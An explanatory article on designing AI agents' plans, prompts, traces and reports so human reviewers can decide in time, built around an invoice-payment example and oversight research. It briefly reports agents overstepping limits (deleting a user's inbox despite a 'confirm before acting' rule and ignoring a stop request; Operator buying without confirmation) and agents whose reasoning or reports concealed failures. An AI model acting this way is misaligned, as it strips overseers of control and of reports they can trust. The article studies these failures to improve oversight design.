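# Designing AI agents' output so that people can decide at the right points in a process

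## What people need to know when they supervise an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent can search a database, open files, run a program or send an email, then continue working from the results, sometimes for hours. A person sets the goal and someone, often the same person, approves certain steps, answers questions, corrects mistakes and checks the result. The person who answers an agent's request or checks its work is the *reviewer*. Reviewers usually see only what the agent writes and what the interface displays, not the work itself, so how well they can decide depends largely on the design of that output.

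### How an agent works

Today's agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes an instruction to use a tool, such as one to read a file or run a search, that instruction is a *tool call*. The software carries it out and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to produce the next step.

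Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for a programming agent, describes what might happen when a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. This sequence isn't written in advance. Each result shapes the next step, and one task can involve dozens of steps. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A finished run is therefore evidence that the model judged the task complete, but that judgment may be wrong.

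The model also works from a limited amount of text, its *context window*, which holds the instructions, the files it has read and the results so far. When the window fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost, so the model may no longer have a rule that the user remembers giving. Some actions also cannot be undone. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, but it cannot make such a copy of a remote database or a live service, and no one can unsend an email.

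### Four hundred invoices

Take a company whose accounts clerk hands an agent 400 supplier invoices. The agent is to match each invoice to a purchase order (the company's own record of what it agreed to buy, and at what price), resolve any mismatches, schedule the payments and email the suppliers. The clerk is the reviewer. Most of the 400 are dull. The trouble lies in four places:

- The clerk told the agent to book the costs to "Q3". The company's financial year starts in April, so that could mean July to September or October to December.
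- One invoice lacks an account code, the number that determines which budget bears the cost.
- Nobody has told the agent how much it may spend without asking.
- One supplier's new invoice carries different bank details from those on file. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may be posing as the supplier.

During the run the clerk sees four kinds of message. The *plan* comes before the work and lists the steps the agent intends to take. If the agent waits for the clerk's consent, this is a *plan approval*. In a *decision request*, the agent asks the clerk to approve, choose, supply information or take over. This may be a *clarification question*, such as which account code to use, or a *permission prompt* to allow or refuse one proposed action, such as a single payment. The *trace* is the account of steps, reasoning and screenshots that the interface displays. The *completion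 report* comes at the end and describes what the agent did and what resulted.

All four can mislead. A plan is only a forecast, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The paper also mentions agents whose written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and agents whose reports concealed failures. The *action log* deserves a separate name because the surrounding software writes it, recording tool calls as they happen, and the agent has no control over the wording. Claude Code keeps such a log in a plain text file on the user's machine. If the agent reports sending 31 emails to suppliers, the clerk can count them in the log.

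### When a person can act on a decision

A *decision point* is a place in a workflow where someone or something has to make a choice that could change what happens next. The invoice run has many, and nearly all are trivial, such as which invoice to open first, but the choice of how to handle the changed bank details is important. The clerk can make that choice only if they are told in time, understand the situation well enough, have a real choice, and have the authority to make it.

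This list owes much to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, written with the European Union's AI Act in mind, argues that a person overseeing a system needs four things to reduce risk reliably. These are *causal power* (an available action that would make a difference), *epistemic access* (knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it), *self-control* (being able to choose that action and carry it out) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to avert the risk). The argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports the four conditions as a whole, but it is hard to think of a case where oversight works without all four, except by luck. Intentions depend mostly on the employer, while self-control depends partly on design because it includes the ability to keep paying attention. For example, the paper describes an overseer of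 autonomous vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander.

People supervising an agent need to know about a payment or email before the agent makes the tool call, because a later correction may not arrive in time to stop it. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while a typed correction waits until the running calls finish. If the invoice agent works the same way, and the clerk spots the suspicious payment in the trace and types "not that one", the payment may go through before the model receives the message.

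Notifying people in time helps little if they don't understand what they are deciding. A prompt that reads "Supplier details updated. Continue?" may arrive in time, but it doesn't give the clerk enough information to decide. The clerk needs the old and new account numbers, where the new one came from, and when the money would leave. Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, which here is just to keep the money from going to the wrong account.

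They also warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems to have influence. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A designer could easily build a milder version into the invoice agent by accident. If the only buttons are "approve all payments" and "cancel the run", the clerk can't refuse one doubtful payment without paying nobody. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates the overseer's capability to act, which includes skill, authority and willingness, from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on such things as effort, delay and the harm a wrong intervention could do. The clerk may be perfectly capable, but the options are inadequate. Adding a button that holds one payment while the rest proceed would fix this.

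Of the things people need in order to make a decision, authority is the one an interface can least provide. Many companies have different people pay suppliers and change suppliers' bank details, to make fraud harder. If a payments clerk isn't allowed to approve a supplier's new account, clicking "approve" on a prompt doesn't make the approval valid, and the request has to go to someone who is authorized.

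### What older research on automation adds

Engineers and psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operator the ones they can't, including taking over when the process goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. The *irony of automation* is that a more advanced system may make the person's contribution more crucial, yet it leaves the person less prepared to make it.

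Watching a process does not replace practice at running it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring operators to write down readings did not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need time to learn the current state of a process. In manually controlled plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who had to step in quickly could act only on minimal information.

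Not all of this applies to agents. An agent that pays invoices can usually hold a payment until the afternoon while a clerk catches up, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop for its pilot. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping was simple and inexpensive. But a pause helps only if the clerk has the information needed to catch up. When the agent stops at invoice 212, the clerk has probably not followed the previous 211, so the agent's output must describe the current state of the work well enough for someone who has not been watching to decide.

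Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent hides a fault in the same way when it fills in the missing account code with the nearest plausible one and carries on without mentioning it.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds the original warnings still pertinent after forty years and adds new ones, including the difficulty of understanding AI systems and seeing their limitations. Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to agents, arguing that continued use erodes the critical skills that oversight requires. This is separate from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many similar prompts. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging, and much of what they cite concerns chatbots and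 writing aids. An accounts clerk supervising an agent could plausibly lose skills in the same way, though it is unclear how quickly.

Supervisors who aren't involved in a task lose *situation awareness*. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises the three levels in Mica Endsley's standard account, from 1995, as perceiving the basic elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near term. A clerk may notice that an account number differs from the one on file without understanding that this could be fraud, or may suspect fraud without realising that the money leaves tonight. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the poor performance of people who have gone from doing a task to watching it and then have to take over. In early experiments with an expert system for a navigation task, people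 with low situation awareness made slower decisions after the system failed, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. To support all three of Endsley's levels, an agent's output should give supervisors the facts that matter, what those facts mean for the task, and what will happen next if nobody steps in.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with how much control people should keep. It divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and allows a different degree of automation for each. So the invoice agent could read and match invoices without supervision and still need consent for every payment. The paper's ten-level scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts on its own and ignores the person.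 Most agents operate in the middle of the scale. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person.

Claude Code's permission mode determines when the agent asks the user before acting. In plan mode, it explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. In manual mode, it asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Another mode allows file edits without asking but still asks about most other commands. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions, an automatic check reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. A user who mistakes one mode for another may wait for a request that never comes. The output must therefore make clear, for each kind of action, whether the agent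 is waiting for consent, will go ahead unless someone objects, or has already acted.

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, used Endsley's levels to specify what a machine should display about itself. Under their *agent transparency model*, an agent's output must show its current state, goals and proposed actions; its reasoning and the constraints it is working under; and the outcome it expects, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. The model covers only the agent, not the whole situation as Endsley's account does, so the clerk could follow all of the agent's reasoning about the new bank details and still need to telephone the supplier.

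Chen and colleagues did not think every display needs all three parts. Under time pressure, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. They also did not expect openness to always raise trust, since a person who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less.

The experiments mostly support the model, though more information did not always help. A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a study by Mercado and colleagues in which students accepted or rejected an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles. They decided best when the display included the plan, the reasoning and the projections, and they took no longer to decide. A replication also found the best decisions with the fullest display, but people were slower. In another experiment, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles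 while an agent recommended changes of route. Adding a short reason ("Dense Fog ahead") to the recommendation improved route choices and reduced complacency, meaning that participants accepted the agent's suggestions less readily. Also showing the age of the information ("1 hour") removed the gain. Participants reported more trust in the two conditions where they performed worse, so user satisfaction may be a poor measure of good oversight.

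The review's explanation is that the age of a fog report is ambiguous, since an hour-old warning might be out of date or might still hold. That seems right, but in a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, even the plain reason harmed those prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else. For the invoice agent, "the price is higher because the supplier added freight" is probably a useful reason, but a match score of 0.83 on its own probably isn't. The experiments used simulated military tasks and displays with a few words or icons. An agent built on a language model produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so its designer will spend more effort leaving things out than finding something to show.

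## Choosing which decisions belong to a person

An agent processing 400 invoices makes thousands of choices. A clerk who had to approve every one would finish sooner by paying the invoices by hand, so someone has to decide beforehand which choices should reach the clerk. The first step is to find the agent's choices, which takes some work because most of them never appear on a screen.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the source code of 40 popular open-source agents. The researchers found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply, split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where each one goes. About 48% of the outputs are *decision-relevant*, meaning that they can determine which operation runs next or that the program runs them as code. Only the program itself or other models use 73% of these, so no person sees them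 before they take effect. AI agents did the tracing and human reviewers checked it, in full or on samples. The decision-relevant category includes any output that can affect a decision, however trivial, and many of them are probably choices like which file to open next.

Some of the decisions that an agent's software makes without a person aren't trivial. STORM, a research agent in the sample, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. A designer who looked only at the screens would miss this decision.

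### Mapping a workflow

The designer can map an agent's decisions in four steps:

1. Do a trial run and read the action log. Mark every tool call that changes something outside the agent's own working files, every place where the instructions allow more than one reading, and every place where a model's reply determines what happens next. A trial run only shows the branches it happened to take, so check the list of tools the agent could have used as well.
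2. Test each point for reversibility, harm, authority, information and values.
3. Assign it to the agent, to a fixed rule or to a particular person.
4. For each point that goes to a person, write down what they need to know, when they must decide, and what happens if they don't answer.

How reversible a decision is depends on when someone tries to reverse it and how much work that takes. Correcting a wrong account code takes a minute this week, but it may take an accountant a day after the company has closed its books for the year. Harm depends on how bad one mistake would be and how often the agent will repeat it. Misreading "Q3" does little damage on one invoice, but the agent would apply the same reading to all 400.

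OpenAI used these two tests for Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. The *Operator System Card* describes sorting tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. It gives the example of an agent buying the wrong shoes, which is only a nuisance, but OpenAI still decided that completing a purchase needed a safeguard such as explicit confirmation.

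The other three tests concern the person. If company rules reserve a decision for the finance manager, the finance manager makes it, even when the agent would get it right. Information is a reason to ask only when the agent can't find it. Only the clerk knows what they meant by "Q3", but the missing account code may be on last month's invoice from the same supplier. More information wouldn't settle a choice of values. Suppose the company has cash for only 300 of the invoices this week. The agent can calculate the late fees for any order of payment, but it can't work out whether the company would rather protect its small suppliers or keep its early-payment discounts.

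A decision belongs to a person if it requires authority the agent lacks. It usually also belongs to a person if it depends on information the agent lacks or on a person's values, unless so little is at stake that a reasonable guess will do, as with the tone of a routine email. Of the other decisions, the designer can leave the small, reversible ones to the agent, write a fixed rule for those whose right answer someone can state in advance, and give the rest to a person.

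| Decision point | What settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoice to open first | Harmless and easy to change | Agent |
| Whether an invoice matches its order when supplier, items and total agree | Someone can state the condition in advance | Fixed rule |
| Whether to accept a small price difference | Little harm, and the finance manager can set a tolerance | Fixed rule |
| What "Q3" means | Only the clerk knows, and a mistake affects every invoice | Clerk, before the run |
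| How much the agent may spend without asking | Authority | Finance manager, before the run |
| Whether to pay a matched invoice within that limit, to the account on file | Hard to undo, but the conditions are clear | Fixed rule |
| Whether to pay an invoice above the limit | Authority and larger harm | Finance manager |
| Which account code to use where one is missing | Easy to correct for now, and earlier invoices may hold the answer | Agent proposes, clerk decides |
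| Whether to accept a supplier's new bank details | Hard to undo, possible fraud, and the payments clerk lacks the authority | Person authorized to change supplier records |
| Which suppliers to pay first if cash is short | Values | Finance manager |
| Whether to send a standard payment notice | Nobody can unsend it, but it does little harm | Fixed rule, with a set template |
| Whether to send an email disputing a charge | Could damage a business relationship | Clerk |

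A person decides at seven of the twelve points. Two of these come up once, before the run, and the other five only for unusual invoices or in an unusual week. The table would be different at another company; where the owner pays the bills, for example, every row that depends on authority would name the owner.

At least one public workflow has a similar structure. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a template for tracking invoice payments on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. A model extracts the details of each invoice, then ordinary code cleans up the output, removes duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

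Of the 6,003 public workflow templates that Tang and colleagues examined, only 167 (2.78%) had a detectable human approval step between a model and an external action such as sending a message. In 41.8%, only program logic separated the two, and in 26.5% the model's output went straight to the action. Public templates are often demonstrations, and a company that adopts one may add its own approvals. The study also covered only designs, so an "external action" could be as minor as adding a row to a spreadsheet.

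### Making a fixed rule hold

An agent may not follow a rule written into its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint. A *prompt-only* constraint is a request to the model that nothing verifies. With a *code-checked* constraint, the program tests the model's output and rejects or repairs violations. The agent has no means of breaking a *capability-bound* constraint. The systems in the study enforced 78% of their constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints on the prompt were prompt-only.

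The payment software should check the invoice agent's spending limit, and the agent should have no tool that can edit supplier records. A sentence in the prompt is enough to set the order in which the agent opens invoices, and perhaps to guide how it words emails.

An agent trained to ask a person for approval can still fail to ask. According to *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI trained the agent to ask for approval before finalizing any significant action, such as submitting an order. An article in the NZ Herald later described a purchase that Operator made without asking. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why the agent occasionally failed to send confirmations. If a payment needs consent, the software that sends the money should block the payment until it has a record of that consent.

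### Planning the decision before it arises

Military planners have long prepared for decisions before they arise. In US doctrine, a decision point is a time and place where the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. The staff work out what the commander will need to know at each one, and the most important items become the *commander's critical information requirements*. Some concern the enemy and the surroundings, and others concern the commander's own forces.

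The staff then work backwards. If a reserve unit needs six hours to reach a bridge, the commander must decide at least six hours before the unit has to be there, and the scouts must report before that. Planners often record the latest time a piece of information will be useful. A report that answers one of the critical requirements goes to the commander at once, while other reports follow the normal routine, so the list also keeps most of what the staff learn from interrupting the commander.

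The same approach can work when a supplier's bank details change. If the company sends its payments to the bank at 5 p.m., a person has to decide before then whether to pay that supplier. They need to know whether someone has confirmed the change by calling the supplier on a number already on file, so the agent should raise the matter early enough for that call. If nobody has decided by 5 p.m., the software holds that payment and sends the rest.

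The physician Jerome Osheroff and colleagues popularized the "five rights", a checklist for *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives doctors and nurses alerts, reminders and advice as they work. The right information should reach the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time in the workflow. For example, a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs should reach the prescriber while they are writing the order, because the same warning in a weekly summary would arrive too late.

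For the invoice agent, the channel is probably the easiest of the five rights to get wrong. The person who can approve new bank details may never open the window where the clerk watches the agent, so a request that appears only there may not reach them. The five rights don't cover which decisions deserve an alert. Neither method helps much with decisions that nobody foresaw, so the agent also needs a general instruction about when to stop.

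### Where review can sit

A person can review an agent's plan, a single action, a batch of actions or the finished result, or write a policy before the agent starts work.

A plan shows the reviewer the agent's approach and assumptions while they are still easy to change. If the invoice agent's plan includes "book costs to July–September", the clerk can correct it with one sentence. People also seem more willing to refuse at this stage. In one count, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't found yet, such as the new bank details on invoice 212, and developers sometimes treat the plan as a proxy for what the agent did.

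Reviewing a single action lets the clerk see the exact amount and account and stop the payment, but it hides patterns across payments. Two payments of $4,900 to the same supplier look fine separately, even if someone split one bill to stay under a $5,000 limit.

In a batch of forty payments, the clerk would probably notice the pair, especially if the interface groups payments by supplier. Batching also makes duplicates and odd totals easier to see. But each payment gets only one line, routine payments wait for the batch to fill, and one click approves all forty. Any payment that fails a check should therefore be a separate request.

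Only the finished result shows a reviewer what happened, such as whether the accounts balance. By then, the agent has already sent any payments and emails. Some actions, such as reading a confidential file, leave no trace in the result. Checking at the end works best for reversible work, and designers can make more work reversible by having the agent prepare drafts. For example, if the agent matches all 400 invoices and schedules the payments for the next morning, the clerk can review the result before any money moves.

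Writing a policy in advance lets the finance manager think about a whole class of cases without time pressure. But the manager can't see the particular case and has to guess which cases will come up.

### How people supervise an agent in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how these choices work in actual use. For the part on Claude Code, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, identify the common reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions.

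When Claude Code itself chose to stop, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. These figures don't include permission prompts from the surrounding software. Even so, a designer who marks only the dangerous actions will miss most of what the agent needs from people, which is information and preferences.

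People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Many of the interruptions to supply context or corrections probably happened where a person knew something the agent didn't and the agent hadn't asked. A designer who recorded these interruptions during the first few weeks of use would see which decision points the workflow map had left out.

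People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

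That may well be right, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so newcomers approved actions one by one partly because they hadn't changed the setting. The study also did not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how many mistakes they let through.

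The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

Another part of the study covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% as irreversible. People were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on simple ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

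Asking a person about every irreversible action may be impractical, even though such actions are rare on average. The 0.8% figure comes from a sample in which nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where undoing a change is often simple. If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, and one sends a payment and another sends an email, then 20% of its actions are hard to reverse. Asking a person about each of these would mean 800 requests in one run, so the table leaves routine payments and notices to fixed rules.

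Claude assigned the labels based on each tool call and its immediate context, not the whole sequence of work, and it could not tell real actions from tests. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper limits. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. The 0.8% figure is good evidence that irreversible actions are a small minority overall, but it is not suitable for planning a particular workflow.

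### When users write the policy

The people who receive an agent's requests could also set the rules for those requests. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

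One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model screened the actions beforehand, letting eight run automatically and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

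The people with a policy blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 97 of 245 (about 40%), compared with 60% in the group that had to approve each action and 54% in the group with automatic screening. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap of about 20 points from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant, but the gap from the automatic screening group did not. Nearly all the required actions went through in every group.

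Most people decided little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest example of people not deciding in advance is private information. No required actions fell into that category, so a "never" rule would have blocked none of them, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they set their rules, and across all the categories "never" rules did block 11 required actions.

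People with a policy may have approved more because they felt that writing the rules had already taken care of safety, but the experiment can't show this. These people saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. Users also may not see all overreach as a mistake, since someone may be glad of $12 travel insurance they didn't ask for. But preference doesn't explain every approval. When prompted about actions they had answered "never" to before the task, participants approved 24 of 56.

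The setting was also artificial, with sessions of about 11 minutes and no real money or messages. Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result. The policy reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the saving in total time, including the time spent writing the rules, was too small to be reliable. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

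Designers shouldn't make "ask" look like the safe middle option, because it postpones a decision. Yan suggests showing people which actions would come back to them under each rule, and offering narrower rules based on recipient, amount or purpose. Under "Ask before spending money", the invoice agent would have to ask about every payment, but under "Pay matched invoices up to $2,000 if the supplier's account hasn't changed in 90 days", it could complete most of the run without asking.

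The software must also recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan separately built a program that uses a language model to categorize tools based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly blocked 4% of the other tools.

### The rules that agent makers publish

People who use commercial agents start from rules written by someone else. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings for an app connected to ChatGPT, such as an email account. "Always ask" requires the user's consent even for reading data. "Allow read actions" requires consent only for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor changes automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include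 this last setting, but it may be available for an individual app.

OpenAI considers an action riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. These criteria cover reversibility and harm, and workplace administrators' controls over apps partly cover authority. Permission settings can't do much about missing information or questions of values, which need more than a yes-or-no answer. The "low-risk" setting also requires users to trust OpenAI's judgment of what is low-risk. Yan cites a review of five commercial agents by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, who found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect.

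Users of Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, do more of the work of choosing which decisions to keep. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the agent a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, and the agent can bring results back for review. This combines a policy written in advance with a check of the finished result, so Yan's findings apply fairly directly. Someone who isn't sure what to delegate will probably choose to be asked.

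The steps left to the user have also changed. Operator handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December 2026, Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, but purchases made with ChatGPT's Wallet feature still required the user's approval.

Workplace products differ in who can relax the approval rules. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that by default need human approval for any action that changes data, but the person who builds an agent can change that default. A clerk using a colleague's agent may therefore be working under settings they have never seen. Defaults can also change between versions of a product. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code still asked by default before running commands or modifying files, but recent versions start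 in auto mode. A company that planned its workflow around the old default would need to review it, because a model may now make some of the decisions the company had assigned to a person.

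## Deciding whether to ask or to proceed

A workflow map specifies who decides at the points the designer foresaw. The agent also meets choices nobody planned for, such as a credit note that could belong to either of two orders. It can stop and ask the clerk or act on its best guess. Answering a question takes some of the clerk's time, but fixing a wrong guess that the clerk discovers afterwards usually takes longer.

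Decision theorists worked out a rule in the 1960s for choosing whether to ask or proceed. The *value of information* is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker gets the answer to a question first. An agent should ask only when that gain outweighs the burden on the person who has to answer.

### Calculating what an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure that an agent built on a language model can follow while it works:

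1. List the things the person might want. Each possibility is called θ (theta), and *b*(θ) is the probability the agent gives it. Together these probabilities are the agent's *belief*, *b*.
2. Work out the value of acting now. The *utility* *U*(θ, *a*) is how good the result would be if the person wants θ and the agent takes action *a*. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility over all the possibilities, weighted by the belief: EU(*a*) = Σ *b*(θ) × *U*(θ, *a*), where Σ means adding up over every θ. The value of acting now, *V*(*b*), is the expected utility of the best available action.
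3. Imagine asking a question *q*. For each possible answer *y*, estimate its probability *p*(*y*) and work out *b*′, the belief the agent would hold after hearing it. *V*(*b*′) is the value of the best action at that point.
4. Average over the answers and subtract the value of acting now: VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*), adding up over every *y*. This is the value of information of the question.
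5. Subtract *c*, the cost of the question to the person. If the best question still has a value above zero, ask it, update the belief and start again. Otherwise, act.

Most of the numbers come from the language model. It outputs its probabilities, predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, and then outputs updated probabilities assuming that reply. Dong and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which keeps the list of possible answers short.

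A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. If both meanings of "Q3" led to the same bookings, asking the clerk which one they meant would be pointless, however unsure the agent was. A simpler and more common method is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level. An agent using this method would ask the clerk anyway. The method also treats a 10% chance of a typing error the same as a 10% chance of losing $20,000.

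### Two bookings and a payment

Suppose the invoice agent assigns an 80% probability to "Q3" meaning October to December, because the company's financial year starts in April, and 20% to it meaning July to September. If utility is measured in minutes of the clerk's time, booking the costs to the right quarter scores 0 and booking them to the wrong one scores −60, because the clerk needs an hour to redo the work. Choosing October to December has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−60) = −12, and choosing July to September has one of −48. The value of acting now is the higher of the two, −12.

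If the clerk answers first, the agent books the right quarter either way, and the expected utility rises to 0. The question saves 12 minutes on average. If the clerk needs five minutes to read and answer it, asking still saves seven minutes overall, so the agent asks.

Suppose the clerk's earlier instructions always used "Q3" for October to December, and the chance of a mistake is only 5%. Asking would save three minutes on average but still take five, so the agent should proceed. The expected time saved equals the time spent asking when the chance of a mistake is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. When the agent proceeds, it should state its assumption where the clerk will see it, for example "Booked to October–December, the third quarter of the financial year", because a clerk who spots a mistake early has less to redo.

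Suppose the supplier with new bank details has sent a $20,000 invoice, the agent puts the chance of fraud at 1%, and money sent to a fraudster can't be recovered. Paying without checking then loses $200 on average. Calling the supplier takes an authorized person 15 minutes, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. Even if the call exposes only nine frauds in ten, it prevents an average loss of $180. It would break even if just one such change in 1,800 were fraudulent. A mistake is less likely here than in either version of the "Q3" example, but the agent should still stop because the payment can't be undone.

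The rule covers only missing information. Even if the agent is sure of the new account, it must still leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

### How the rule performs

Dong and colleagues tried the procedure with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases based on a patient's conversation with a doctor, and a right answer was worth ten times as much as in the animal version. The third task was to predict which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and color removed from the request.

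The researchers compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding because the researchers tuned the alternatives separately for each condition but did not tune the rule. The table gives Gemini's combined scores on the two guessing games, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

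| Cost of each question | Best alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The rule helped most at an intermediate cost and lost at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than an agent that never asked. With accurate estimates, this shouldn't happen on average, because an agent following the rule can always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

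*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that the user may correct the agent after it acts, which earlier work had mostly ignored. The agent compares the estimated value of asking and then acting on the answer with the estimated value of acting at once. The second estimate adds what the agent would learn from a correction and subtracts the trouble the correction would cause the user. The agent asks only if asking has the higher estimated value.

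In a simulated kitchen, the agent had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied about 50% of the preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask good questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

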